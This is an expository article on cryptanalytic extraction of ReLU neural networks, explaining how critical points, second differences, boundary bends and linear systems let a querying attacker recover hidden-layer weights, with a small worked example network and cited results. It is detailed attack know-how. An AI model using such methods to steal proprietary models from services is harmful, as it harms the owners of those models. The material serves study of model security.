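# Recovering the deeper-layer weights of ReLU networks from queries, and telling which neuron a critical point belongs to

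## ReLU networks, critical points and the recovery of the first layer

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Companies often sell this kind of access to neural networks while keeping the weights, the numbers that make up the network, on their own servers. Some extraction attacks aim only for an imitation that does the same task about as well, while others try to recover the weights themselves. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats recovering the weights as a code-breaking problem. It compares the weights to a secret key, the attacker's inputs to chosen plaintexts, and the layers to the rounds of a block cipher, which an analyst strips off one at a time.

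The attack targets networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. The graph of such a network's output consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off, and its direction depends on that neuron's weights. An attacker who can find and measure the creases can work back to the weights.

### Layers, neurons and linear regions

A fully connected network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. Layer i therefore turns its input h into Aᵢh + bᵢ, where each row of the matrix Aᵢ holds the incoming weights of one neuron and the vector bᵢ holds the biases. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and each of their results goes through the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function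 max(0, v), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these definitions with a network small enough to check by hand. It is a 2-3-2-1 network, meaning it has two inputs, x and y, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output. With the hidden neurons numbered from 1 to 5, the weights are as follows.

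| Neuron | Layer | Incoming weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | first | (1, −1) | −2 |
| 3 | first | (0.5, 2) | −5 |
| 4 | second | (2, −4, −1) | −2 |
| 5 | second | (−3, 4, 5) | −3 |
| output | last | (1, −1) | 3 |

At the input (2, 1), the first-layer neurons have the values 4, −1 and −2, and the ReLU turns these into 4, 0 and 0. Neuron 4 then has the value 2·4 − 2 = 6. Neuron 5 has the value −3·4 − 3 = −15, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 6 − 0 + 3 = 9.

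A neuron is active at an input if its value before the ReLU is positive, and inactive if it is negative. The activation pattern is the list of active neurons, which at (2, 1) are neurons 1 and 4. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always returns its input unchanged or always outputs zero, so the network is an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Around (2, 1) this function is 2(x + y + 1) − 2 + 3 = 2x + 2y + 3. A linear region is a connected set of inputs with the same activation pattern. The example network has 18 linear regions.

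Matrices express the same fact for networks of any size. Let Iᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron of layer i and a 0 for every inactive one. The local linear map of layer i is the product

Γᵢ = Iᵢ Aᵢ · Iᵢ₋₁ Aᵢ₋₁ · … · I₁ A₁,

and a small step Δ in the input changes the outputs of layer i by ΓᵢΔ. At (2, 1) the rows of Γ₁ are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), because only neuron 1 is active in the first layer. At (2, 3) neuron 3 is active as well, and the rows become (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 2). There the network computes 1.5x + 8. Someone who has already recovered the first i layers can calculate Γᵢ at any input without sending a single query, and the attack on deeper layers relies on this.

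The point (2, 2) lies between (2, 1) and (2, 3), and neuron 3 has the value 0.5·2 + 2·2 − 5 = 0 there. A critical point is an input at which some neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly zero, and it is said to witness that neuron. A neuron's critical points form its critical boundary, which for neuron 3 is the straight line 0.5x + 2y = 5. With more inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a flat hyperplane, since the neuron's value is an affine function of the input. The boundaries of deeper neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones.

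### What the attacker may do, and what counts as success

The raw-output setting usually assumes that the target is a fully connected ReLU network and that the attacker knows its architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. The attacker may submit any input, including inputs no ordinary user would send, and sees the network's complete numerical output. The network computes in 64-bit arithmetic. This precision matters because the attack subtracts nearly equal numbers, which cancels their leading digits and leaves only the trailing ones.

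In a talk on their work, Carlini and colleagues said that queries can reveal a network's parameters, but they qualified this heavily. The claim covered small, fully connected networks that had a few layers, used double precision and were not deliberately built to be pathologically hard. Even under these favorable conditions, they recovered at most about 40 bits of precision out of a theoretically conceivable 56.

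Later work has loosened several of the conditions. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite attacks on other architectures and activation functions, and attacks that use only the predicted class. They also note that rounding the outputs does not generally prevent extraction, since an attacker can estimate slopes over longer intervals. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) tested how well first-layer weights can be estimated in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Combining all of a network's outputs improved the estimates, particularly at 32 bits, but the experiments used networks with one hidden layer and did not include the search for critical points.

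The goal is to build a network that computes the same function as the original. Carlini and colleagues count the functions as the same if, for inputs drawn from a chosen set, the copy's output is within ε of the original's with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the original output.

No attacker can recover the original list of weights exactly, because different lists produce the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged if the next layer's weights on them are swapped too. Also, for any positive c, max(0, cv) = c·max(0, v), so multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the next layer's weights on that neuron by c restores the original function. In the example, neuron 3 could have the weights (1, 4) and the bias −10 instead of (0.5, 2) and −5, if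 its weights into neurons 4 and 5 were −0.5 and 2.5 instead of −1 and 5.

Both ambiguities are harmless because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the attacker solves for each layer using the recovered version of the layer before it, so the new weights automatically come out in the matching order and scale. Carlini and colleagues suspected that other kinds of equivalence exist, because some of the networks they extracted agreed with the original to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on nearly all inputs but had weights that their procedure could not line up with the original's.

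The attacker can therefore hope to learn only a neuron's signature from its boundary. The signature is the neuron's incoming weights up to one common factor. This factor is harmless only if it is positive, but it may be negative.

### Finding a critical point

Critical points are too rare to hit by chance, so the attacker searches for them along a random straight line through the input space. Along this line, the output is a chain of straight segments, and each corner is a critical point. If the slopes at two places on the line differ, at least one corner lies between them. The attacker can locate a corner by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes roughly one more query per additional bit of precision.

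Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, introduced a shortcut. Suppose the interval runs from a to b, the outputs at its ends are f(a) and f(b), and the slopes there are m_a and m_b. If exactly one corner lies between them, it must sit where the two straight pieces meet:

t* = a + [f(b) − f(a) − m_b(b − a)] / (m_a − m_b),

and the output there must be f(a) + m_a(t* − a). The attacker then queries the network at t*. If the answer matches the prediction, the attacker accepts t* as a critical point. If it does not, the interval contains more than one corner, and the attacker splits it and tries again. This fixes a corner to more than 20 bits with a constant number of queries.

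The vertical line x = 2 in the example network shows both outcomes. Between y = 1 and y = 6 the output goes from 9 to 1, with slope 2 at the lower end and −7 at the upper. The formula predicts a corner at y = 1 + (1 − 9 + 35)/9 = 4, with an output of 15. The actual output at (2, 4) is 11, so the attacker rejects the guess and halves the interval. On the lower half, from 1 to 3.5, the output goes from 9 to 11 and the slope from 2 to 0. The predicted corner is at y = 1 + 2/2 = 2 with an output of 11, and a query at (2, 2) confirms it. The upper half contains a corner at y = 32/7, about 4.57.

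The check can fail when several corners happen to produce an output that matches the prediction. The attacker then accepts a false point and misses the real ones. Carlini and colleagues considered such cases pathological and did not encounter them in practice. Liu and colleagues refer readers to extra conditions that guard against them.

A first-layer neuron switches exactly once along any line that is not parallel to its boundary, because its value rises or falls steadily. A long enough line that is parallel to none of these boundaries therefore crosses all of them. A deeper neuron can switch more than once on the same line, as neuron 5 does at y = −12/7 and y = 32/7. The search alone does not distinguish the corner at y = 32/7 from the one at y = 2.

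### From the kink to the weights

Let x* be a critical point of a first-layer neuron with weights a and bias b, and suppose that no other neuron is critical there. Close enough to x*, all the other neurons keep their state. The network then has the form

f(x) = (an affine function) + c · max(0, a·x + b),

where the number c collects everything that the later layers do to this neuron's output. This holds however many layers follow, since with fixed activation patterns they amount to a single linear map.

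To isolate the neuron, the attacker takes a small step ε along one input axis in both directions and computes the second difference, f(x* + εeⱼ) + f(x* − εeⱼ) − 2f(x*), where eⱼ is the step of length one along axis j. The affine part cancels. Because a·x* + b = 0, the rest is

c · [max(0, εaⱼ) + max(0, −εaⱼ)] = cε|aⱼ|.

The factor cε is the same for every axis, so dividing the result for axis j by the result for axis k cancels it and leaves |aⱼ|/|aₖ|, the ratio of the two weights' magnitudes.

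A step along both axes at once reveals whether the two weights have the same sign. The result, cε|aⱼ + aₖ|, equals the sum of the two separate results if they do and is smaller if they have opposite signs. Comparing every weight with one reference weight in this way determines the whole row up to a single factor.

At the critical point (2, 2) of the example network, where the output is 11, a step of ε = 0.1 produces these numbers:

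| Direction | Output after a step forward | Output after a step back | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11.15 | 10.8 | −0.05 |
| (0, 1) | 11 | 10.8 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 11.15 | 10.6 | −0.25 |

The weight on y is four times as large as the weight on x. The last result is the sum of the other two, so the weights have the same sign and the signature is (1, 4). The neuron's value at (2, 2) is zero, so its bias must be −(1·2 + 4·2) = −10. Neuron 3 has true weights (0.5, 2) and bias −5, so the attacker has recovered it multiplied by 2. At (3, 1), a critical point of neuron 2, the three second differences are −0.4, −0.4 and 0, so that neuron's weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, which matches the row (1, −1).

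All this depends on a step too short to switch any other neuron. A neuron whose value at x* is z switches during a step only if the step changes that value by more than |z|. Wu and colleagues counted how often a probe crossed two first-layer boundaries in six image-classifying networks, which had been trained to push neurons towards similar weights as a defence meant to make them switch together. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, none of the hundreds of thousands of probes did so. With steps of 0.001, between 19 and 10,385 probes did in each network. The step cannot be made arbitrarily short, because rounding errors eventually become larger than the difference being measured.

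There are other ways to take the same measurement. Carlini and colleagues first describe comparing the slopes on the two sides of the boundary, which preserves the relative signs of the weights. This needs two step sizes, one much smaller than the other, and loses so much accuracy in floating-point arithmetic that they preferred the second difference and the extra sign test. When a network has several outputs, Abad and colleagues use all of them. The change in slope across a boundary is then a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same neuron's weights, and they estimate the common direction from all the rows together. This takes no extra queries, since each query returns every output.

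### The sign that stays unknown

The measurements at (2, 2) fit the signatures (1, 4) and (−1, −4) equally well. Near that point the network computes 2x + 2y + 3 − max(0, v), where v = 0.5x + 2y − 5, which can also be written as 1.5x + 8 − max(0, −v). The neuron is active above the line 0.5x + 2y = 5 in the first formula and below it in the second. The two max terms differ by v, which is affine, so a change in the affine part makes up the difference and no measurement near the critical point can tell the two signatures apart.

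The choice of sign still matters because the next layer can undo a positive factor but not a negative one, since max(0, −v) is not a multiple of max(0, v). An attacker who chose the wrong sign would treat neuron 3 as inactive where it is active. One bit per neuron is therefore still unknown after its signature is complete, and a separate step, sign recovery, has to determine it from information gathered further away.

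### From gradient queries to ordinary ones

The idea of reading weights off a change of slope goes back to Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They studied services that explain a model's decisions by returning its gradient, the slope along each input axis. They considered networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The gradient is constant within a linear region, and across the boundary of neuron i it changes by exactly that neuron's input weights times its output weight, up to sign. A binary search along a random line finds each change. They proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, on the order of h log h queries suffice with high probability for a hidden layer of h neurons, whatever the number of inputs.

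Jagielski and colleagues replaced the gradients with small differences between ordinary outputs and got the method to work on trained networks, still with a single hidden layer. They used about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries on networks with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits. The copies classified all 10,000 test images as the originals did, except the copy of the largest network, which differed on two. The method's weakness was that about one slope estimate in 10,000 was bad, which made a weight wrong and, through it, the neuron's bias.

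Carlini and colleagues reduced the errors and extended the attack to deeper networks. On a network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, the largest error in any weight fell from about 0.3 with the earlier method to less than one billionth with theirs, which used twice as many queries. The deepest network they attacked had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons.

### Removing the first layer

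In a network with several hidden layers, the line search returns critical points from all of them. Carlini and colleagues identify the first-layer points by looking for repeated signatures. They collect enough points to expect at least two for every neuron, which for N neurons takes somewhat more than N log N points if all neurons turn up equally often. They then treat every point as if it belonged to the first layer. Two points on the boundary of the same first-layer neuron produce the same signature. In the example, (6, 1) is another critical point of neuron 3, and probing there again gives a ratio of 4 between the weights. Points from deeper neurons usually produce different signatures, even when they belong to the same neuron. For neuron 5, the ratio is −14 at (2, 32/7) and 6/7 at (9, 2.5). The attacker keeps the signatures that recur and discards the rest, which works well for the first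 layer but is less reliable for deeper ones.

Once the attacker has recovered the signatures, biases and signs of the first layer, they can compute that layer's outputs for any input. They then treat these outputs as the inputs to the remaining network, which has one layer fewer, and repeat the procedure until only the last layer is left. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving a system of linear equations that relates the recovered outputs of the last hidden layer to the network's outputs. Earlier queries can be reused to set up this system.

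The repetition is not exact, however. Jagielski and colleagues had stopped at one hidden layer because they could not tell which layer a critical point came from, they could not control the inputs of a deeper neuron directly, and small errors in one layer grew in the next. Without direct control of the inputs, the attacker has to calculate the weights differently. In the first layer, the attacker isolates a weight by changing one input and holding the others fixed. The inputs of neuron 4 are the outputs of neurons 1, 2 and 3, which the attacker can change only by changing x and y. Near (2, 3), a small step along x raises the output of neuron 1 by the length of the step and that of neuron 3 by half as much, while the output of neuron 2 stays at zero for any small change in x or y.

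## Why the boundaries of deeper neurons bend

Each input to neuron 4 of the example network is zero wherever the first-layer neuron supplying it is inactive. The value of neuron 4 therefore follows a different formula on each side of a first-layer neuron's boundary, so neuron 4's own boundary bends where it crosses that one.

### One flat piece per region

Take a neuron in layer i with incoming weights a and bias b. Where all the neurons in earlier layers keep their state, layer i − 1 outputs Γx + γ, where Γ is the local linear map Γᵢ₋₁ and γ is a constant vector. The neuron's value is then

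a·(Γx + γ) + b = (Γᵀa)·x + (a·γ + b).

The inputs where this equals zero form a flat hyperplane, and the vector Γᵀa is its normal, which is perpendicular to it. Γᵀa is the sum of the rows of Γ, each multiplied by the neuron's weight on the corresponding output. The rows of inactive neurons are zero, so only the weights on active neurons affect the normal.

Within each region defined by the earlier layers, a deeper neuron's boundary lies on a single hyperplane, so it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that this holds for all networks except a set of measure zero, so it holds with probability 1 when the weights are random.

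Suppose a deeper neuron's boundary meets the boundary of neuron j in the layer just before. Let Γ be the matrix of the local linear map from the input to that earlier layer's outputs. Row j of Γ is some vector r on neuron j's active side and zero on its inactive side, while the other rows are the same on both sides. The normal of the deeper neuron's boundary therefore changes by aⱼr, where aⱼ is the weight connecting neuron j to the deeper neuron and r is the normal of neuron j's boundary. If the deeper neuron is in the second layer, r is neuron j's row of first-layer weights.

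If the crossed neuron is more than one layer back, its output reaches the deeper neuron along several paths through the layers between. A sum over the paths through active neurons then replaces the connecting weight, with each path contributing the product of its weights. The change is still a multiple of the crossed boundary's normal because the deeper neuron's value is continuous. The formulas on the two sides agree along that boundary, so they can differ only in how they vary perpendicular to it.

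### The boundary of neuron 4

Neuron 4 has weights (2, −4, −1) and bias −2. Where only neuron 1 is active in the first layer, neuron 4's value is 2(x + y + 1) − 2 = 2x + 2y, so its boundary there lies on the line x + y = 0. Following the boundary in both directions from this region gives all four of its pieces.

| Active first-layer neurons | Boundary of neuron 4 | Normal | Where the piece runs |
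|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.5x + 5 = 0 | (1.5, 0) | straight up from (−10/3, 10/3) |
| 1 | 2x + 2y = 0 | (2, 2) | from (−10/3, 10/3) to (1, −1) |
| 1 and 2 | −2x + 6y + 8 = 0 | (−2, 6) | from (1, −1) to (46/7, 6/7) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −2.5x + 4y + 13 = 0 | (−2.5, 4) | up and to the right from (46/7, 6/7) |

At (1, −1) neuron 2 becomes active, and the normal changes from (2, 2) to (−2, 6). The difference, (−4, 4), is neuron 4's weight on neuron 2, −4, times neuron 2's row, (1, −1). At (−10/3, 10/3) neuron 3 becomes active, and the normal changes from (2, 2) to (1.5, 0). The difference is −1 times neuron 3's row, (0.5, 2). The boundary crosses neuron 3's line again at (46/7, 6/7). The normals on both sides differ from those at the first crossing, but the change is again −1 times (0.5, 2).

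Because of the bends, two boundaries can cross more than once. The five boundaries of the example network divide the plane into 18 regions, while five straight lines make at most 16. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of various shapes to read handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space. Before training, a network with N neurons had about N²/2 regions, roughly as many as N straight lines would make, and training changed the number little. They did not find the exponential growth that is possible in principle with many layers.

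### What an attacker can learn from a bend

Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, with exceptions of measure zero and under an assumption discussed below, a neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and nowhere else. So if two boundaries cross and only one bends, its neuron is in the deeper layer. At (1, −1), for example, the boundary of neuron 4 bends while that of neuron 2 continues straight. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer, as at (−10/3, 88/21), where the boundaries of neurons 4 and 5 cross. Both can bend at the same point only if a third boundary also passes through it.

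The attacker can work out the connecting weight from the size of the bend, but must first fix the scale of the normals. Fitting a line to each side of the bend at (1, −1) gives each normal only up to an unknown factor, for example as (1, 1) and (1, −3). Correctly scaled normals must have the same dot product with (1, 1), the direction of neuron 2's line. Here the dot products are 2 and −2, so the attacker multiplies the second normal by −1 to get (−1, 3). Subtracting the first normal from this gives (−2, 2), which is −2 times the row of neuron 2.

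At the other bend, the crossed line runs in the direction (4, −1). If the attacker has measured the vertical piece's normal as (1, 0), its dot product with this direction is 4, while that of the middle piece's normal, (1, 1), is 3. Scaling the vertical normal by 3/4 makes the two equal and gives (0.75, 0). Subtracting (1, 1) from this leaves (−0.25, −1), which is −0.5 times the row of neuron 3. Only neuron 1 is active in the middle piece, so the normal (1, 1) is its row with a weight of 1. The signature of neuron 4 is therefore (1, −2, −0.5), half of the true weights (2, −4, −1).

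The same measurements also determine the signs of the first-layer neurons, which second differences do not. The bend at (1, −1) gives a weight of −2 regardless of the side on which neuron 2 is active, because choosing the other side reverses both the row and the direction of the change. But if the attacker wrongly took neuron 2's row to be (−1, 1), the neuron would be active along the middle piece and contribute −2 · (−1, 1) = (2, −2) to the normal there. No choice of signs for neurons 1 and 3 and weight on neuron 1 could then make the total (1, 1). Rolnick and Kording recover all the signs of a layer this way, from a system with more constraints than unknowns.

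### Recovering a network from its bends

Rolnick and Kording turned these observations into a theorem and an algorithm. The theorem applies to a fully connected ReLU network of any depth that meets three conditions. The network must compute different affine functions in any two neighboring regions (the Linear Regions Assumption), each neuron's boundary must be a single connected piece, and the boundaries of any two neurons with a weight between them must intersect. The full set of boundary points then determines the architecture and all the weights and biases of the hidden layers, up to the order and positive scaling of the neurons, again with exceptions of measure zero.

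Their algorithm approximates the boundaries through queries and does not need to be given the architecture in advance. It begins with long line segments far from the origin, where the boundaries are further apart and easier to distinguish. At each boundary point on a segment, it finds more boundary points nearby and fits a hyperplane to them by linear regression. It then checks distant points on that hyperplane. If all of them lie on a boundary, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron. The number of distinct hyperplanes that pass this check gives the width of the first layer.

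The remaining points belong to deeper neurons. From each one, the algorithm moves along the flat piece of the neuron's boundary and calculates, without queries, where that piece should next meet a known boundary. It then queries the network around the predicted meeting point. If the traced boundary is missing there, it must have bent earlier, at the boundary of a neuron not yet recovered. The traced neuron is then in a layer beyond the one under attack, and the algorithm sets the point aside for later. Otherwise, the algorithm fits the new piece on the far side and measures the bend. It continues until the traced boundary has crossed the boundary of every neuron in the previous layer, or until it reaches a step limit.

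Rolnick and Kording could not simply reuse the first-layer procedure on the outputs of the recovered layers, because ReLU networks are hard to invert even when their weights are known.

### Crossings that are missing or invisible

The small example network breaks two of the theorem's conditions. The boundary of neuron 4 never meets that of neuron 1, because when neuron 1 is at zero, the other two inputs can only lower neuron 4's value, which is then at most −2. The attacker can still find the weight between the two neurons because neuron 1 is active along the whole boundary of neuron 4 and contributes to every normal vector of that boundary. So an intersection is sufficient for recovering a weight but not always necessary.

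The Linear Regions Assumption fails along part of the line x + y = −1, the boundary of neuron 1. Between (−76/15, 61/15) and (7/8, −15/8), neurons 4 and 5 are inactive on both sides of the line. The output is 3 on either side, so no query near this stretch can reveal that neuron 1 has switched.

A weight is harder to recover when the later neuron's boundary lies wholly on the earlier neuron's inactive side, because the weight then contributes to none of the boundary's normals. For example, suppose a network has a single input x, its first-layer neurons output p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and a second-layer neuron has the value wp + q − 1, where w is negative. This neuron switches at x = −1, where p is zero. For positive x its value is wx − 1, which is negative, so it is never active together with the neuron that outputs p. Changing w from −1 to −100 therefore has no effect on the output.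 No attack can determine such a weight, and a copy of the network does not need its exact value.

The weight can also affect the network's output without affecting the boundary. A neuron with the value wp − q + 1 and a positive w also switches at x = −1, but it stays active for all larger x. Its output for positive x is wx + 1, so w affects the slope of the network's output there. If this is the only second-layer neuron, the kink at x = 0 reveals w once the neuron's output weight is known. If the layer also has a neuron with the value vp − q + 2, where v is positive, the slope for positive x is cw + dv, where c and d are the two neurons' output weights. Many pairs of w and v then produce the same function. Rolnick and Kording likewise concluded that when one neuron's state always forces the other's, whether the weight is ambiguous can depend on the rest of the network.

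Boundaries can also cross without bending. If neuron 4 had a weight of zero on neuron 2, its boundary would run straight through (1, −1), and the two neurons would seem to be in the same layer. If its weight on neuron 3 were also zero, its boundary would be the entire line x + y = 0, with the same signature, (1, 1), at every critical point, just like the boundary of a first-layer neuron. Exact zeros have probability zero when weights vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't need to cover them, but engineers create them when they prune a network by setting small weights to zero.

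A very small weight causes a similar problem in practice. If the weight on neuron 2 were −0.001, the boundary would turn by only about 0.03 degrees at (1, −1). At a distance of 100 from that point, the bent piece would be 0.05 away from the straight continuation, so it helps to test a hyperplane far from the point where it was fitted.

Even with the unaltered network, an attacker who queries only some of the inputs may be unable to detect the second layer. In the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, neurons 2, 3 and 5 are never active, and the output is 3 + max(0, 2x + 2y). The only crease there is the straight line x + y = 0. A network with a single hidden neuron would produce the same outputs, so the attacker could not tell from queries inside the square that the crease comes from the second layer.

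A first-layer boundary is a complete hyperplane, so a bend proves that a neuron is not in the first layer, provided that both pieces belong to the same neuron. If no bend is found, the neuron could still be in any layer. Later attacks use the same one-sided test to reject critical points from layers beyond the target layer.

### How often the weights are determined

Rolnick and Kording regarded disconnected boundaries as relatively rare, and the talk accompanying their paper described boundaries as generally connected unless there are few inputs. Their algorithm can recover the pieces of a disconnected boundary separately and then match them to the same neuron. It needs no change to handle boundaries that close up on themselves, but random lines may miss them.

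Whether the boundaries intersect depends on the network's shape. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, there is a set of weights with positive measure that the network's function determines up to the order and scaling of neurons. They also estimated how common such weights are in randomly initialized networks by comparing each network's functional dimension with its largest possible value. The functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights and biases alter the function.

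With three hidden layers and as many inputs as neurons per layer, the count reached the maximum in 25% of networks of width 5, 48% of width 10 and 66% of width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were only 1%, 3% and 5%. Because the experiment used a finite sample of inputs, it could underestimate these shares but not overestimate them. It did not cover trained networks.

The improvement with width may come from having more inputs. A flat boundary fails to intersect a bent one only if the bent one curves away from it in every dimension, which is less likely with more dimensions. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the number of inputs at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly.

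However, missing intersections are probably not the main cause of the ambiguity. A pair of neurons that are never active together lowers the functional dimension by one, but in the distributions with several peaks, the peaks were about one layer width apart. Grigsby and colleagues suggested other mechanisms, such as a later layer flattening the differences that earlier layers create, but did not settle the question.

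Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the positive result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of weights and biases that the function determines up to the order of neurons and scaling. Since each hidden neuron has one free scaling factor, the largest possible functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, which is 20 − 5 = 15 for the shape of the example network. They also constructed networks that are ambiguous even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function, so removing unnecessary neurons does not always remove the ambiguity.

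### Cost and depth in practice

Rolnick and Kording expected the number of queries for the first layer to grow in proportion to n·N·log n₁, where n is the number of inputs, N the total number of hidden neurons and n₁ the number in the first layer. Hitting every first-layer boundary takes about log n₁ lines, each line crosses a number of boundaries proportional to N, and fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to n. For deeper layers, the number of queries depends on how easily the algorithm finds the crossings. In favorable arrangements it could grow in proportion to the number of weights, since one crossing is enough for each weight.

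Rolnick and Kording tested the algorithm on untrained networks, on networks trained to memorize 1,000 random points and on networks trained to read handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers to high accuracy. It also recovered the second layer of networks with two hidden layers and 10 neurons in the first. It sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights, but this did not prevent it from finding the others. The theorem covers any depth, but the experiments did not test recovery beyond the second layer. They noted that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

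Carlini and colleagues compared Rolnick and Kording's method with their own attack. On a network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons, Rolnick and Kording's method used about 4.2 million queries, 64 times as many as the attack. Its largest weight error was about 0.0002, while the attack's was less than a ten-billionth. With hidden layers of 20 neurons, the method used about 34 million queries and failed to recover the network in ten attempts, while the attack succeeded with about 140,000.

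## Solving for a deeper neuron's weights along random directions

Rolnick and Kording recover a deeper neuron's weights from the bends in its boundary, one bend at a time. Carlini and colleagues instead measure the kink at a single critical point along several directions, then solve a system of linear equations for several weights at once. They need the system because a step along one input axis isolates a single weight only in the first layer.

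### Why stepping along the axes is not enough

The point (4, 0) is a critical point of neuron 4 in the example network. The first-layer neurons have the values 5, 2 and −3 there, so they output 5, 2 and 0. The value of neuron 4 is therefore 2·5 − 4·2 − 2 = 0.

A step of length ε along x raises the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 by ε each. The value of neuron 4 changes by (2 − 4)ε, so the second difference is 2ε. A step along y raises the output of neuron 1 by ε and lowers that of neuron 2 by ε, so the second difference is 6ε. A step along both axes gives 4ε, which is less than the sum of the other two, so the x and y coefficients have opposite signs. An attacker who treated neuron 4 as a first-layer neuron would conclude that its signature is (−1, 3). This vector is normal to the neuron's boundary at (4, 0), but the neuron's weights are (2, −4, −1).

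A well-chosen direction sometimes solves the problem. At (4, 0), a step along (1, 1) runs parallel to the boundary of neuron 2 and changes only the output of neuron 1. But at (10, 3), another critical point of neuron 4, all three first-layer neurons are active. A step that changed only the output of neuron 3 would have to run parallel to the boundaries of neurons 1 and 2, which is impossible because those boundaries are not parallel to each other. Carlini and colleagues note that changing a single hidden value is difficult in general, and impossible in expansive networks, where some layer has more neurons than inputs.

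Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, use the term "space of control" for all the small changes an attacker can produce in a layer's inputs around a given point. Its dimension is the rank of the local linear map Γ, which is the number of independent directions in which those inputs can move. At (4, 0) the dimension is two, because the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 can vary independently while neuron 3's output stays at zero.

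For a given input, the dimension can fall but not rise from one layer to the next. If half the neurons of the first layer are inactive, about half the dimensions disappear there. Later layers usually remove fewer, because each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions before the next ReLUs act on them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that the dimension typically settles after the first few layers.

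### The kink along an arbitrary direction

An attacker who has recovered the earlier layers can calculate how the hidden values change. Knowing this is enough, so the attacker does not need to control the values individually.

Suppose a neuron in the target layer has weights a and bias b, and let x* be a critical point of this neuron and of no other. Let Γ be the local linear map of the previous layer at x*. If the attacker moves from x* by a short step εΔ, the outputs of the previous layer change by εΓΔ. The neuron's value is zero at x*, so it becomes εa·(ΓΔ) after this step and −εa·(ΓΔ) after an equal step in the opposite direction. The ReLU keeps the positive value and sets the other to zero, so the neuron's outputs after the two steps add up to ε|a·(ΓΔ)|.

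All the other neurons keep their state, so the rest of the network is affine and cancels in the second difference. The later layers multiply the neuron's output by some number c. The result is the lemma on which the attack rests, here in the form that Liu and colleagues use:

f(x* + εΔ) + f(x* − εΔ) − 2f(x*) = cε · |a·(ΓΔ)|.

In the first layer, Γ is the identity matrix, so the hidden step ΓΔ is Δ, and a step along axis j gives cε|aⱼ|, as before. In a deeper layer, the attacker calculates the hidden step by running the recovered layers forwards. The attacker therefore never has to find an input that produces a chosen set of hidden values, an inversion that Rolnick and Kording considered difficult.

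The number c is the same for every direction at a given critical point, but it can differ between two critical points of the same neuron because it depends on which neurons are active in the later layers. Each critical point therefore gives the weights up to a factor specific to that point.

### Removing the absolute value

The absolute value prevents the attacker from using the lemma directly as a linear equation. Suppose the attacker has measured the second difference along a direction Δ and along a reference direction Δ₀. Let α = a·(ΓΔ) and β = a·(ΓΔ₀). Dividing the first measurement by the second cancels cε and gives |α|/|β|, but not the sign of α/β.

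A third measurement, along Δ + Δ₀, determines whether α and β have the same sign. The hidden step for the sum of two directions is the sum of their hidden steps, so this measurement is proportional to |α + β|. As in the sign test for first-layer weights, |α + β| equals |α| + |β| if the signs agree and the difference between |α| and |β| if they do not.

The two possible outcomes differ by twice the smaller kink, so rounding errors can make the test unreliable when one direction is almost parallel to the neuron's boundary. Such a direction is a particularly bad choice for Δ₀, because the attacker divides every other measurement by the kink along Δ₀.

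The attacker compares every direction with the same reference, so the only unknown sign left is that of β. Reversing it reverses all of the neuron's weights, so sign recovery must determine one sign per neuron.

### The system and the number of directions

Let Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on be the chosen directions, and let yₘ be the signed ratio of the kink along Δₘ to the kink along Δ₀. Every direction contributes one linear equation,

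(ΓΔₘ)·w = yₘ,

with y₀ = 1. The unknown vector w is a/β, the neuron's weights up to a common factor.

If s neurons of the previous layer are active at x*, the system has s relevant unknowns, and the attacker needs s directions whose hidden steps are linearly independent. Independent input directions are not sufficient, since two different input steps can produce the same hidden step. Random directions give s independent hidden steps with probability 1 if Γ has rank s. If the rank is lower, adding more directions at the same point will not determine all the weights.

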